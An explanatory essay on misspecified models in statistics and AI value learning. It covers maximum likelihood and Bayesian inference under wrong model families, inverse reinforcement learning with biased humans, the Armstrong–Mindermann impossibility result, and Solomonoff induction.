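# Getting the model right or tolerating a wrong one: two approaches to misspecification in learning systems

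## What a misspecified model is and what learning does with one

A statistical model is a mathematical description of how some data came about. A learning procedure uses the data to set the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model is misspecified when no setting of the parameters makes the description true. Statisticians have studied misspecification since at least the 1960s, and few would claim that their own models are free of it. They often quote George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful.

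Misspecification matters particularly in AI safety because engineers often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to do. Instead, they have the system infer it from what people choose or demonstrate, using a model of how people behave. If that model is wrong, the system may reach a wrong conclusion about what people want, and more data may only make it more confident in that conclusion.

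A learning system does not choose among all conceivable hypotheses. Its designers give it a model family, also called a hypothesis class: all straight lines, say, or all coins with a fixed bias, or all the functions that a neural network of a certain size can compute. Write f(y | x, θ) for the probability of an output y, given an input x, under the member of the family with parameter θ. Write g(y | x) for the true probability. The family is well-specified, or realizable, if there is some value θ₀ for which

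f(y | x, θ₀) = g(y | x) for every x and y.

A model family is misspecified, or non-realizable, if no value of its parameters matches the process that generates the data. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, an essay for AI safety researchers by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives essentially this definition. Whether a family is misspecified depends on what it is used to model. Straight lines are a well-specified family for the stretch of a spring under small weights, but a misspecified one for the distance a dropped stone has fallen, which grows with the square of the time.

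### The closest member of a wrong family

Maximum likelihood has been the standard way to fit a model since R. A. Fisher advocated it in the 1920s. It chooses the parameter that makes the observed data most probable. If the model family contains the true distribution, then under some technical conditions the estimate converges to the true parameter as data accumulate. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the estimate still converges when the family does not contain the true distribution, and whether the value it converges to means anything.

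Under suitable conditions it does settle, on the member of the family closest to the truth. "Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(g‖f) = E[log g(X) − log f(X)],

where the average E runs over data X from the true distribution g. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A set of lecture notes, Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), gives the reasoning in a few lines. Maximum likelihood maximises the average of log f(X | θ) over the sample. By the law of large numbers, that sample average approaches the true average E[log f(X | θ)], which equals E[log g(X)] minus the divergence between g and the member with parameter θ. The first term does not involve θ. Making the whole as large as possible therefore means making the divergence as small as possible. Econometricians call the resulting parameter the pseudo-true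 value, a fair name for something that looks like an answer and has no truth behind it.

Suppose a planner models the wait for a bus with an exponential distribution, in which the chance of a bus arriving in the next minute is the same however long a passenger has already waited. The buses actually run every 20 minutes and passengers turn up at random, so the true waits are spread evenly between 0 and 20 minutes. The maximum-likelihood fit of an exponential model matches the average wait, so the fitted mean is 10 minutes. The fitted model's divergence from the truth is 1 − log 2, about 0.31, and no other exponential distribution does better (a mean of 5 minutes would give 0.61). The model gives the correct average wait, but it also gives a 13.5 per cent chance of waiting more than 20 minutes, when the true chance is zero. A million more observations would not change that figure.

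The usual error bars are also wrong. In an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the mean, so the textbook formula uses a standard deviation of 10 minutes, while the true value is about 5.8. This makes the planner's error bars about 1.7 times as wide as they should be. If the true waits had varied more than the model allows, the error bars would have been too narrow. White derived more general formulas that stay valid when the model is wrong, an early example of designing for a wrong model instead of repairing it. The corrected error bars measure how precisely the data locate the closest member of the family, but not how far that member is from the truth.

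### Why the answer depends on where the data came from

In a regression, where the aim is to predict y from x, the divergence also averages over the inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs. The "closest" member is therefore the closest over the inputs the learner happened to receive.

Steinhardt illustrates this with a straight line fitted to data from a quadratic curve. To work through an example, let y = x², possibly with added noise that averages zero. If the model treats the noise as normal with constant spread, maximum likelihood is the same as least squares, and the slope of the best line is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. For inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], both quantities equal 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the average point (1/2, 1/3), so the intercept is −1/6. For inputs spread evenly over [1, 2], the variance is still 1/12 but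 the covariance is 1/4, so the slope is 3, and the average point (3/2, 7/3) gives an intercept of −13/6.

| Inputs spread evenly over | Best line | Largest error in that range | Prediction at x = 10 (truth: 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | y = x − 1/6 | 0.17 | 9.8 |
| [1, 2] | y = 3x − 13/6 | 0.17 | 27.8 |
| [0, 2] | y = 2x − 2/3 | 0.67 | 19.3 |

The first two lines are each accurate on the inputs they were fitted to, but at x = 10 their predictions differ by a factor of nearly three and both are far from the truth. The last row pools the two sets of data, which gives a line with a larger error on the inputs it was fitted to and no real improvement outside them. These errors don't come from a shortage of data, since infinitely many observations would produce the same lines.

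The same thing can happen unnoticed in ordinary research. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Richard Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) imagine a study of pay and education in which women's and men's incomes follow the same curve. If the two groups differ in how much education they have, straight-line fits will give them different slopes, and an analyst may well report that schooling pays off differently for women and men. The slopes differ because the groups sit on different parts of the curve. If the true relation were a straight line, both groups would have the same slope. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses this contrast to define a regression model as misspecified when its best-fitting parameters depend on the distribution of the inputs. This definition is useful because an analyst with data from several settings can look for that dependence.

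A wrong model is more likely to look right when the data come from one narrow setting because, as *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out, approximations work better over narrow ranges. For the quadratic, the largest error of the best line over an interval of width w is w²/6. Cutting the width to a tenth reduces the error to a hundredth, and over a narrow enough interval any noise will hide it. With one input variable, a plot over a wider range would reveal the curve. With hundreds of variables, nobody can draw that plot, and even the "range" of the data is hard to define.

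### A Bayesian learner with unlimited data

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis in the family instead of choosing one. These initial probabilities are its prior. As data arrive, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them well, and the updated probabilities are its posterior. Considering many hypotheses does not rule out misspecification, because the true one may lie outside the family. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero, however small. Given a grain of truth, the learner's predictions for what it goes on to observe converge on the correct ones. Without it, the true hypothesis starts at probability zero and stays there whatever the data, because each update only multiplies its probability by another number.

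The posterior instead behaves much like maximum likelihood. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that for independent observations, and under conditions on the prior and the complexity of the family, the posterior concentrates near the member with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Their result covers families that no finite list of parameters can describe. Robert Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, had already shown that the posterior may end up confined to a set of several points and need not settle within it.

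A fair coin shows how that can happen. Suppose the learner allows only two hypotheses, that heads come up one time in three or two times in three. Both are wrong, and equally far from the truth. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so if the learner began with even odds, the odds are now 2 raised to the number of heads minus tails. In 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is ordinary, and it puts the odds at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 for one of the hypotheses. The learner is therefore almost always confident in a wrong hypothesis, and sooner or later the surplus will reverse and make it just as confident in the other.

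Under both theorems, the learner at least ends up near its best hypothesis. When the data are not independent draws from one distribution, there may be no best hypothesis to approach. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to one research programme on misspecified learners, gives an example with a coin. The learner assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. Its forecast follows Laplace's rule of succession, which sets the probability that the next flip is heads to (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the coin has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the coin instead strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast converges to 1/2. A learner whose family included the alternating pattern would predict perfectly, but 1/2 is a tolerable summary and the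 best that this family offers.

Now suppose the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run of heads, Laplace's rule gives a probability of exactly 2/3 for another head, but the next flip begins a longer run of tails. By the end of that run, the forecast for heads has fallen to about 1/3 (0.35 after 15 flips, 0.34 after 63), and an even longer run of heads begins. The forecast favors the wrong side for the first 11 flips of the run of 32, the first 21 of the run of 64 and the first 43 of the run of 128. These stretches keep growing as the sequence continues.

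The learner's confidence also grows. After 127 flips, the posterior for the coin's bias centres on 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.04. After 255 flips, it centres on 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The estimate has moved by about eight times the earlier standard deviation, but the updating rule doesn't detect a problem because it only compares hypotheses inside the family with one another. The sequence itself follows a pattern simple enough for a child to continue.

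### Two other problems that look similar

Misspecification is different from overfitting, in which a flexible model with too little data fits the noise. More data fixes overfitting but not misspecification. The lines fitted to the quadratic were still wrong with unlimited data. The usual defence against overfitting, a smaller or more constrained model family, also makes misspecification more likely, because shrinking the family makes it less likely to contain the truth.

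Misspecification also differs from a lack of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would single out one value of it. Suppose every customer in a café buys one tea and one bun, and the till records only the total. A model that treats each total as the price of a tea plus the price of a bun is correct, but a million receipts would not reveal either price, because they are the wrong kind of data. A single sale of a bun on its own would reveal both. Under a misspecified model, by contrast, the data can single out one value very precisely even though that value is wrong.

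### Right about the choices, wrong about the chooser

The errors described so far are in predictions, where someone can in principle catch them. Errors are harder to catch when the quantity of interest is a latent variable, which is part of the model but is never observed. In Steinhardt's example, an economist records which drinks people buy and wants to infer the utility of each drink, meaning how much people value it. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include temperatures.

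In an invented example, a customer chooses a cold drink over a hot one 90 per cent of the time on warm days and 30 per cent of the time on cool ones. Half the days are warm, so 60 per cent of the purchases are cold drinks. The economist's model has one fixed utility gap u between cold and hot drinks and assumes that the customer picks cold with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ). Fitting the model to the overall 60 per cent gives u = 0.4, a mild preference for cold, but the customer's choices correspond to u = 2.2 on warm days and u = −0.8 on cool ones. The model therefore matches the overall share of cold drinks but gets the share wrong on both warm and cool days. If a new stall opened only on warm days, the model would predict that 60 per cent of its sales would be cold drinks, when the actual share would be 90 per cent.

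Squeezing the utilities together in this way is one of several distortions Steinhardt lists. The model may also become more uncertain about everyone's tastes, or it may rely on something that is correlated with the weather. For example, if the receipts show who bought sun cream, the economist may conclude that people who buy sun cream especially like cold drinks.

The example also shows a gap in the initial definition. If the only data are the drinks bought, one per day, and the weather is independent from one day to the next, a fixed probability of 60 per cent reproduces their distribution exactly, so the model is well-specified by the formula. It is wrong only about the unobserved part, because it has one fixed utility, whereas the customer's preference changes with the weather. For a model with latent variables, a true description of what generates the data must also be true of the hidden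 part, and testing the model on more receipts of the same kind cannot establish that it is.

Inferring what people want has this structure. The usual formal version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts from a person's behaviour and infers the reward function that the person is pursuing. In the formulation that Steinhardt and Evans use in a companion essay, the system knows the possible states of the world, the actions open to the person, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and it observes what the person does in various states. The reward function is the latent variable because, as they stress, human values are never directly observed.

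To infer rewards from actions, the system needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule linking the two. The simplest rule is that people always take the best action available. A common alternative that allows for mistakes, Boltzmann rationality, has people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total future reward that the action leads to if all later choices are optimal, and β sets how reliably they pick the better option. With β = 1 and two actions whose values differ by 1, the person takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. The rewards the system infers depend heavily on the rule. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the behavioural model assumes that people know all the relevant facts, the system will infer that this person wanted a walk. If the model allows for ignorance, the system will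 treat the same walk as evidence that the person wanted coffee.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the behavioural model as a function that maps a reward function to behaviour. The model is misspecified if it differs from the function that actually produces the behaviour, even if it could account for everything observed. The model in the cold-drinks case is misspecified under this definition, but not under the earlier formula. They distinguish misspecification from IRL's lack of identifiability. Two different reward functions can make exactly the same behaviour optimal, so even a perfect behavioural model leaves some ambiguity about the reward.

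Both difficulties arise in training current chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people compare pairs of responses and the system fits a reward function to their choices. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the standard model for such comparisons can identify only differences in reward, since adding the same amount to every response's reward changes no comparison. This ambiguity is harmless when the system only has to rank responses to the same prompt, but an error in the assumed link between what raters value and what they click on can make that ranking wrong.

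### Two ways to respond

One response is to ensure in advance that the model family contains the truth or comes very close to it. For IRL this means better models of human behaviour, and for general-purpose learners it means hypothesis classes broad enough to include the real world. The other response is to tolerate misspecification by assuming that the family is wrong and looking for guarantees that hold anyway, for instance by replacing the single probability distribution in a learner's belief with a set of distributions, called a credal set. Few researchers hold either position without qualification. Skalse and Abate accept that findings from psychology can make behavioural models more accurate, but they also hold that no realistic model will ever be free of misspecification, so they ask how much of it must be removed before the inferred rewards deserve any trust.

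## The case for modelling people correctly

A system can imitate people without inferring what they want. With enough recordings of expert drivers, for example, it can learn to drive about as well as they do. But to do better than the people it learns from, it needs a behavioural model, because it has to separate what they were trying to do from their mistakes.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty by assuming away all the others. Suppose a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because real systems will never have so much to work with, but he still considered it wide open.

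The table includes the person's mistakes, but nothing marks them as mistakes. In most of machine learning, a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces what the person would have done. Doing better than the person requires a model of their errors, so Christiano treats the error model as the central problem.

In narrow tasks such as driving, people are close enough to rational that a model can treat their errors as a little random noise. Christiano doubts that this works for tasks such as designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is probably no easier than describing their behaviour in full. He also allows that progress in cognitive science might show that the question is badly defined. Anyone who tries to get the model family for human preferences right is betting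 that the question has an answer and that better knowledge of human error will lead to it.

### A person who procrastinates

Steinhardt and Evans show what a system can gain from knowing about a single bias. Alice has 9 days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, for a penalty of 1, or relax, for no penalty. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She gets no reward if she misses the deadline. The system knows the penalty for working and has to infer R by watching her. Alice relaxes every day until the last possible day, when she does the work.

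Waiting gains Alice nothing, so if she were fully rational she would write the paper on day 1 if it was worth writing, and otherwise never write it. Her actual behaviour makes sense if she discounts the future hyperbolically, valuing something d days away at 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1, she prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), and her preference reverses when day 30 arrives.

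This produces procrastination. Suppose k = 1 and the paper brings a reward of 2.5 the day after Alice writes it. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off. Each day she faces the same comparison and puts it off again, until day 9, when she can no longer postpone it. The choice is then between 0.25 and nothing, so she works.

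Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on Alice's choices with two model families. One assumes that people maximise reward, apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown strength. After Alice relaxes for six days, this model assigns a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, meaning she doesn't care about the paper. When she finishes the paper on the last day, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it started. A rational person without noise would never behave this way, so the model attributes the whole sequence to noise, and random choices carry no information about R.

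The other family contains the same people plus hyperbolic discounters with an unknown k. Under this family, the probability that Alice doesn't care never becomes high. Here, this mainly protects against a confident mistake, which can matter a good deal. An assistant that trusted the narrower model on day 7 might drop the paper from her schedule.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built a family of models that covers false beliefs as well as discounting. Their simulated people look for somewhere to eat on a small grid of streets. Each has a utility for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a discount strength and a noise level. Some discounters are "naive" and don't foresee that they will give in to temptation. A naive walker who prefers the vegetarian café takes the shortest route to it and stops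 at a doughnut shop on the way. A "sophisticated" walker foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. The algorithm infers all these quantities together from the route, without having to settle on one explanation. For example, if the noodle shop is closed, a walker who takes the longer route may be avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

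In one test the walker buys doughnuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. According to a model without time inconsistency, the walker prefers doughnuts and the café visit is noise. The richer model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three routes, 54 per cent also thought the walker preferred the café. Both figures are close to 50 per cent, and matching human guesses is a weak standard, as Evans and colleagues recognise in calling for alternatives. Their better evidence comes from 120 people who had first seen the walker go to the café twice. These people rated temptation, given in to or avoided, as the most plausible explanation of the routes.

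A person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer if the system models the bias correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so the move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which reward is larger. Anca Dragan, who studies how robots learn from people, and her colleagues have since proved that under certain conditions a better model of people guarantees a better estimate of their reward function.

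### Three ways to explain a smoker

Evans and colleagues also describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model that assumes this person wants to smoke will predict tomorrow's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values. In the cold-drinks example, the missing information was the weather, which a thermometer could have measured, but even a complete record of the smoker's behaviour would not settle what the smoker values.

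Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. They write π for a person's policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A behavioural model p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and the pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. The system already knows π perfectly, as in Christiano's easy problem, and must split it into p and R.

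Any reward function will fit. Pick one at random, and let p be the behavioural model that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The pair then predicts everything the person does. Some of the compatible pairs are very simple, and applied to the smoker they look like this:

- **A rational person with reward R.** Let R give 1 point for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and let p always choose the action with the highest immediate reward. The smoker wants every cigarette.
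- **An anti-rational person with reward −R.** Reverse the reward and let p always choose the worst action. The smoker hates every cigarette and unfailingly does what they hate most.
- **A fixed policy with zero reward.** Let p return π regardless, and let every action be worth nothing. The smoker has habits and no preferences.

All of these make exactly the same predictions as the realistic account, in which the smoker wants to quit and gives in. But an assistant would behave very differently depending on which one it acted on. With the reward −R, it would try to stop the person from doing anything they normally do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the danger by regret, the reward a system loses compared with the best possible policy. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function consistent with the evidence gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur.

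IRL is ambiguous even when people are rational, but that ambiguity is milder because watching them in enough different environments can remove the part that matters. More environments don't help here, because π already covers behaviour in them.

Scientists in every field face countless hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this approach fails here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only a short addition, applying p to R, to produce π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The three accounts above add only a few lines of code to π, so a realistic account can be at most slightly simpler than they are. The realistic account also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which the reward is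 reversed and the behavioural model reverses it back, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language in which those few extra lines are short. One could invent a language with a very short name for the right answer, but choosing it would require knowing the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also suspect that realistic accounts are much more complex than the degenerate ones, because they have to state how strong every bias is and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The argument doesn't depend on this conjecture, since a near-tie in complexity already leaves the system without a reason to pick the realistic account.

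The result limits how much a wider model family can help. A family that contains every possible model of behaviour includes the true one, so it cannot be misspecified, but the reward function is no longer identifiable. Learning human preferences therefore requires a family wide enough to include real people and narrow enough for their behaviour to be informative about what they prefer.

### How much has to be assumed

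Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and weaknesses all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, combined with enough data, will let a learning system infer people's wants and weaknesses too.

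*Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a survey written for AI safety researchers, lists several candidate assumptions. A system might assume that regret indicates a mistake, or that what people say they want should mostly agree with what they do. Either assumption would help with the smoker, who says they want to quit.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. The call is the same in both cases, but the reasoning is different. One could read off the reasoning from a computer program with clearly labelled variables, but with a brain, someone would first have to work out what the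 activity stands for.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether weak assumptions are enough in practice. Designers can add biases to a behavioural model one at a time, but nobody has a full list. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of people who keep forgetting a password. A system with no model of forgetting might infer that they enjoy resetting it. Shah and colleagues instead used a neural network as the behavioural model. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy, and training is supposed to give it whatever biases the person has.

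Both versions of the method use a network to model how a person plans, and both assume that the person plans in the same way on similar tasks. Each version adds one further assumption. In the first, the system is given the person's rewards on some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 of these, freezes it, and looks for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour on 1,000 other tasks. The second version has no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. It trains the network to imitate a rational planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

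Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of people: a rational walker, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted walker who sees only nearby rewards, and two walkers who overestimate or underestimate their chance of slipping. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. They moved around 14-by-14 grids, each with 7 squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The score is the reward that a perfect planner earns by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the published scores.

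| Method | Six walkers without noise | Six walkers with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the biases, with known rewards on other tasks | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learn the biases, starting from rationality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Learn the biases with neither assumption | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Train the network on a rational planner only | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Train the network on a Boltzmann planner only | 75 | 85 | 80 |
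| Replace the network with exact planning and a fixed model of rationality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the biases did better on average than either fixed assumption. Much of the advantage comes from not having to know in advance whether a person is noisy. Without noise, a network trained only on a rational planner did just as well, even though five of the six walkers were biased. Learning a bias helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters. For them, the score rose from 76 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption to about 99 per cent when rewards on other tasks were known.

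The neural network was also an imperfect planner. On the walkers without noise, exact planning scored nine points more than a network trained to imitate a rational planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the gain from learning biases, and they recommend a middle ground between learning from data and building in known biases. But their main comparison used the rational walker without noise. On the noisy walkers, exact planning scored 48, far below both methods that learned the biases, so the conclusion depends a good deal on how noisy real people are.

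The version with neither assumption illustrates the impossibility result. On new maps, it predicted 72 per cent of the rational walker's moves, while the next best method predicted 64 per cent. Yet the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, about what random ones would earn. Exact planning predicted only 26 per cent of the same walker's moves, but its inferred rewards earned 98 per cent of the maximum. High accuracy is hard to reach because several moves are often equally good. Even so, a designer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the one whose rewards were about as useful as random ones.

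Real people may be harder to model. They probably have different biases on different tasks, as Shah and colleagues point out, and nobody can look up their true rewards. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah about the paper, suggested paying people in lottery tickets, a partial remedy from economics. Anyone who prefers winning to not winning should value two tickets exactly twice as much as one, so the experimenter knows the reward.

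In the same interview, Shah partly defended the Boltzmann model. He mostly agreed that a behavioural model need only give every action a decent probability and rank better actions higher. Bradley–Terry models, which fit chatbot rewards to human comparisons, rest on a similar idea. But a Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, so making the same mistake every time is improbable, like a coin always landing tails, and the system will sooner conclude that the person wanted the result. Shah had also given up the paper's original motivation, that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function and researchers had to supply the right one.

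### Models trained on millions of human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a network trained on real people's choices. It is much larger than Shah's networks, which learned from simulated walkers. Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model made by Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. The training adjusted the model only to predict those choices.

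For participants left out of the training data, Centaur assigned a typical probability of 64 per cent to the response each person made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. (Both figures are converted from the published average log-likelihoods.) Centaur did better than these models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in kinds of experiment that were not in the training data, and did so better than Llama without the extra training.

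Christiano had expected something like this. He wrote that ordinary progress in AI would probably make human behaviour fairly predictable, and that he cared about the work that would remain after that. Centaur is a step towards his table of everything a person would do. But even with a perfect version, a system would know π fully and, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, have no way to divide it into wants and mistakes. Binz and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they aim to develop a theory of cognition and don't discuss inferring preferences.

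Critics doubt that Centaur is a good model even of behaviour. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a series of choices unaided. Suppose one of two options gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds they swap. A model that expects people to repeat their last choice will be right on most rounds, but if it makes the choices itself, it will never switch. When Centaur played this game, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the old option to the end. The original Llama was worse at prediction but switched more like the simulated learner used as the standard.

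Namazova and colleagues also ran Centaur on a task in which people explore more when they have more rounds left, and found no such effect in Centaur. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task, but they compared total reward and an estimate of how much participants value information, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better option as the rounds went by. A model can match people on overall measures while making different choices along the way, which matters if those choices are supposed to reveal what someone wants.

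Centaur may also succeed by a shortcut. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) sets out the strongest form of this suspicion, that a participant's earlier choices already contain everything useful for predicting the next one, so a model could ignore the instructions, the options and the feedback. Two tests of this idea in 2025 covered only four experiments each and could not show whether a model used the content of the text or only its layout. A model that relied only on past choices would have learned people's habits without learning what the choices were about.

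Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour is evidence of human-like mechanisms. This matters in practice for preference inference, because researchers who follow the suggestion to look at how a person reaches a decision can use Centaur only if its internal workings resemble the person's.

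Centaur can still help researchers find explicit behavioural models. In one experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these choices, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. A revised, interpretable rule that combines the two considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

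Psych-101 could also supply something like the known rewards in Shah's experiment. In many of its tasks participants try to earn points, so researchers have a fair idea of what they wanted and can study how they pursued it. The lessons would be useful only if people plan similarly outside the laboratory. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants come mainly from Western, educated and rich societies.

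*Cross-Centaur* (2026) comes closer to the problem of preferences. Its model has to predict what a person will do in one task from what they did in another. A lasting preference and a lasting bias would each show up in both tasks, so accurate prediction is not enough to distinguish them.

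## The case for hypothesis classes that contain the true world

A learning system has to predict people and everything else in its environment, including machines, markets and other learning systems. For models of the environment, there is a strong argument for getting the model family right. If the family contains the true environment, a Bayesian learner's forecasts provably become accurate, and mathematicians have defined a family that contains every environment a computer program could generate.

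### What a grain of truth buys

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the basic result in 1962. Their theorem concerns the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations, μ, and the learner's forecast, ξ, which averages its hypotheses in proportion to their prior probabilities. If every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ξ, the two forecasts almost surely merge. This means that as observations accumulate, the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ assign to any future event, given the observations so far, shrinks to zero. These events can involve the whole remaining sequence, not just the next observation.

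A grain of truth guarantees this condition, because if μ has prior probability w, then ξ gives every event at least w times its true probability. The theorem doesn't require independent observations, so it applies to the coin with doubling runs, where Laplace's rule failed, as long as that pattern is in the family.

The theorem gives no bound on how long merging takes. In 1978 Ray Solomonoff gave one for a very wide family, in which each hypothesis is a computer program and a program K bits long has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴷ. In a world that produces one bit at a time without randomness, the shortest program that outputs the same bits predicts every bit correctly. If that program is K bits long, the learner's probability for the sequence so far never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. Whenever the learner gives the bit that comes next a probability of one half or less, the probability for the sequence at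 least halves, so this can happen at most K times, however long the learner runs. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the learner makes at most 1,000 such mistakes.

For worlds that involve chance, write pₜ for the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the earlier bits, and qₜ for the learner's probability. Solomonoff's bound is

E[Σ (pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K ≈ 0.35 K,

where the sum runs over all bits, without end. It follows from the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The learner gives every sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability, so the divergence of its forecast from the truth is at most K ln 2 over any number of bits. This total is the sum of the expected divergences at the individual bits, and at each bit the divergence is at least twice the squared error.

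For a 1,000-bit world, the total squared error is at most 347. A forecast that misses by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so on average at most about 34,700 forecasts will miss by 0.1 or more, out of infinitely many. The bound is this low even though the true program starts with a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A world that takes 2,000 bits to describe has a bound only twice as high. The description length depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most the length of a translator between the two.

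These results cover only what the learner goes on to observe. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that an agent may stay wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how harmful this can be, using the game of matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

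Suppose player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three, though either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But if each player's prior gives a very high probability to earning nothing ever again after any departure from the current routine, neither will risk a change, so neither finds out that the fear is groundless. Both players have a grain of truth, and both correctly predict what they see.

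A standard remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. The randomness makes it explore enough to learn to act well in the long run, but exploring in the real world can cause harm.

### Why no machine can run the ideal learner

Solomonoff's learner is uncomputable. Some programs run forever without producing output, and no general test can identify them. No other method of computing the learner's forecasts would work either. Suppose a machine could compute them. One could then write a program that runs this machine and always outputs the bit to which the machine gives the lower probability. Because a program produces this sequence, it belongs to the family, and the learner should make only finitely many mistakes on it. But the program is built so that the learner makes a mistake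 at every step, so the machine cannot exist. A computer can still approximate the learner by running more and more programs for longer and longer. Its estimates will approach the right values, but no one can tell how close they are at any given time.

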